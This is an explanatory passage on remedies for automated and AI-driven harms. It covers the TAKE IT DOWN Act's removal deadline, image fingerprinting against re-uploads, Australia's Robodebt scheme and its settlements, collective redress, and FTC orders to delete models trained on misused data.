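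The Act's wording gives them reason for concern. It sets a deadline and protects a platform from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith because the publication appeared unlawful. Mondaq's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* explains that it's also unclear whether a request is "valid" as soon as the form is complete or only if the claim is true.

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 requests to remove images, of which 500 are false. At €10 per check, checking them all would cost €100,000. Removing every image without checking would cost almost nothing, because the 500 people whose lawful images were removed would have little power over the platform.

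This is a good argument for changing the Act, but not for dropping the deadline. A platform can restore a lawful image, although the image may have missed most of its audience by then. Nobody can retrieve an intimate image from the people who saved it. It therefore makes sense to remove images first and check them afterwards, provided that uploaders can object. American copyright law gives uploaders a formal way to object, but this Act does not. If only the 500 wronged uploaders objected, checking their cases would cost €5,000. Some abusers would object too, but their images could stay down while the platform checked.

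### Blocking re-uploads

A platform that has removed an image can keep its fingerprint, a code computed from the image, and compare it with the fingerprint of every new upload. If the fingerprint is exact, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so the platform won't match the altered copy. PhotoDNA can recognise slightly altered copies because it computes the code from the picture's general visual pattern, so similar pictures get similar codes. The platform treats two images as the same if their codes differ by no more than a set limit.

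Suppose each fingerprint is a string of 64 ones and zeros, the platform has a list of a million banned images, and the codes of unrelated pictures are random:

| Differing digits allowed | Chance that a harmless upload matches the list | False matches per billion uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 27 million | about 37 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | about 10 million |

A strict limit lets through cropped or heavily edited copies, and a loose one blocks innocent pictures. Every system has to make this trade-off, although these figures don't describe any actual system, because real images are not random and many real fingerprints are longer. A platform can ease the trade-off by blocking close matches automatically and sending doubtful ones to a person.

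Victims can also make fingerprints themselves. StopNCII.org, for adults, and NCMEC's Take It Down, for images of people under 18, create the fingerprint on the person's own device, so the image doesn't have to leave it. Participating platforms then check uploads against the fingerprint. NCMEC's service is separate from the Take It Down Act.

Both services are free, but some companies charge a great deal for similar help. Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted* reports that in October 2026 the FTC obtained a court order stopping an Ohio firm from operating. The FTC alleges that the firm defrauded customers of more than $60 million, charging $1,499 to $20,000 for services it often didn't deliver, including removing images. The firm is contesting the order.

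Fingerprints work much less well against image generators. Making a fingerprint requires a copy of the picture, which the victim of a deepfake may never have seen. A generator can also produce a new picture of the same person in seconds, and its fingerprint won't match any on the list. Fingerprints could have kept particular Grok images from being posted to X again, but only restrictions on Grok itself could prevent it from making new ones.

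### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Money is easier to return than an image. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long even that can take, and how much it leaves unrepaired.

Robodebt was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. From 2015 the government compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with their yearly income in tax office records. If the figures didn't match, it often spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Like the averaging of quarterly wages in Michigan, this created false debts for people with irregular work. They had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

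Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. By late 2016 the automated system was sending out about 20,000 letters a week.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The government begins to use averaging in a pilot |
| September 2016 | The automated scheme begins in full |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member finds a debt based on averaging unlawful |
| November 2019 | The government concedes a test case and stops relying on averaging alone |
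| May 2020 | It promises to refund about A$721 million |
| November 2020 | It settles a class action for a further A$112 million |
| July 2023 | A Royal Commission publishes its report |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay another A$475 million |

When the Federal Court approved the first settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Roughly 381,000 of them had paid A$751 million, or nearly A$2,000 each on average. The government refunded that money and cancelled the rest of the debts. Including the two settlements, it has agreed to pay about A$1.34 billion in cash, or 1.8 times what it collected. The second settlement came ten years after the pilot began and almost six years after the government abandoned averaging.

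Individual challenges could clear one person's debt, but they did little to stop the scheme, and hundreds of thousands of others kept paying theirs. The government didn't appeal against the tribunal's 2017 decision, so no higher court ruled on the question. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, Centrelink recalculated her debt as zero, leaving her nothing to dispute. It took another case, Deanna Amato's, to get a court order that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

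The size of the settlements depended on what the lawyers could prove. The 2020 settlement of A$112 million came to less than A$300 for each person who had paid, and mostly compensated them for the time they had been without their money. After most victims had waited for years, the Royal Commission uncovered evidence in the government's internal records of what officials had known. The claimants' lawyers used it to reopen the case, and the second settlement was more than four times as large.

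The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. A suicide can rarely be attributed to a single cause, but no settlement could repair those losses. Other people described fear, shame, and a lasting distrust of the government. If someone still avoids claiming benefits years later because of Robodebt, a refund doesn't cover the money they lose.

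Holmes decided against recommending a special compensation scheme. She argued that people's circumstances varied too much for any criteria to be fair to everyone, and that examining each case would be enormously expensive. She thought the money would do more good if it went towards higher benefits. That might well help more people, but victims who no longer claim benefits would get nothing extra.

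### Redress without individual claims

In *collective redress*, a court or agency decides a shared question once for everyone affected. If people have to join the case, many will miss out because they don't know about it or don't have time. Australian class actions include everyone who fits the description of the affected group unless they opt out. An organisation can also use its own records to pay people automatically. Australia was able to refund many Robodebt victims this way because Centrelink knew who had paid and often had their bank details.

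A company can avoid paying for most of the harm it causes if people have to claim their money back. Suppose a faulty program costs a million people €20 each, and claiming a refund takes an hour of paperwork. If 5 per cent of them claim, the company pays €1 million for €20 million of harm. If preventing the fault would have cost €3 million, the company saves money by leaving it in place. If it had to repay everyone automatically, prevention would be cheaper.

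Collective redress also reduces the need for individual hearings. In Michigan, claimants had not appealed most of the fraud findings, and the appeals system was overloaded. A single court ruling on averaging for all claimants could have allowed the agency to reverse many of the findings without a separate hearing for each. The agency would still have needed to review cases individually to find out who owed money for another reason.

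The main drawback of equal payments is that they work badly when losses are unequal. Suppose 990 people each lose €200, while ten lose their homes and €50,000 each. An equal share of the total loss is €698, more than three times what most people lost but only 1.4 per cent of the largest losses. It would be better to pay everyone €200 automatically and let those who lost more claim the rest individually. The organisation would then have ten difficult cases to examine instead of a thousand.

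Automatic payment also depends on accurate records. The organisation that made the original mistake may have the wrong amounts, and former customers may have moved house or changed banks. For harmful posts, there is often no list of victims. For example, X can see who asked Grok for an image, but it may not know the name of the woman in it.

### Orders to delete a model

A company that trains a model on data it had no right to use can keep profiting from the model even after it deletes the data. To prevent this, the FTC has ordered some companies to delete the models as well. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without properly telling them, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models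 or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used a facial recognition system that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Its 2023 settlement with the FTC required the company to delete the images it had collected and any models it had built from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

These orders work only if someone knows which models came from which data. If a company trained one model on stolen photos, used it to label a second collection, and trained another model on those labels, the later model benefited indirectly from the stolen photos. A regulator can't trace that connection unless the company kept records of each step. Developers may also have downloaded copies of the models that the company can't take back.

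Deletion comes too late for outputs that have already spread. In 2019, three years after the 2016 US election, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete its Facebook data and any algorithms derived from it. The company was already bankrupt. The order could prevent further use of the data, but voters had already seen the advertisements.

The same would be true of Grok. Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained it on child sexual abuse material. If a court found the accusations true, it would have a strong reason to order the model deleted, because xAI would otherwise keep benefiting from the abuse. But deleting the model would not remove the pictures already on X or on people's phones.

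Deleting everything at once could make other remedies harder. The logs may be the only record of which photos users uploaded and where the altered versions went, and lawyers may need the model to show how it behaved. A court should therefore order the company to take the model out of service immediately, preserve the evidence under strict access rules, and delete it only when victims no longer need it.
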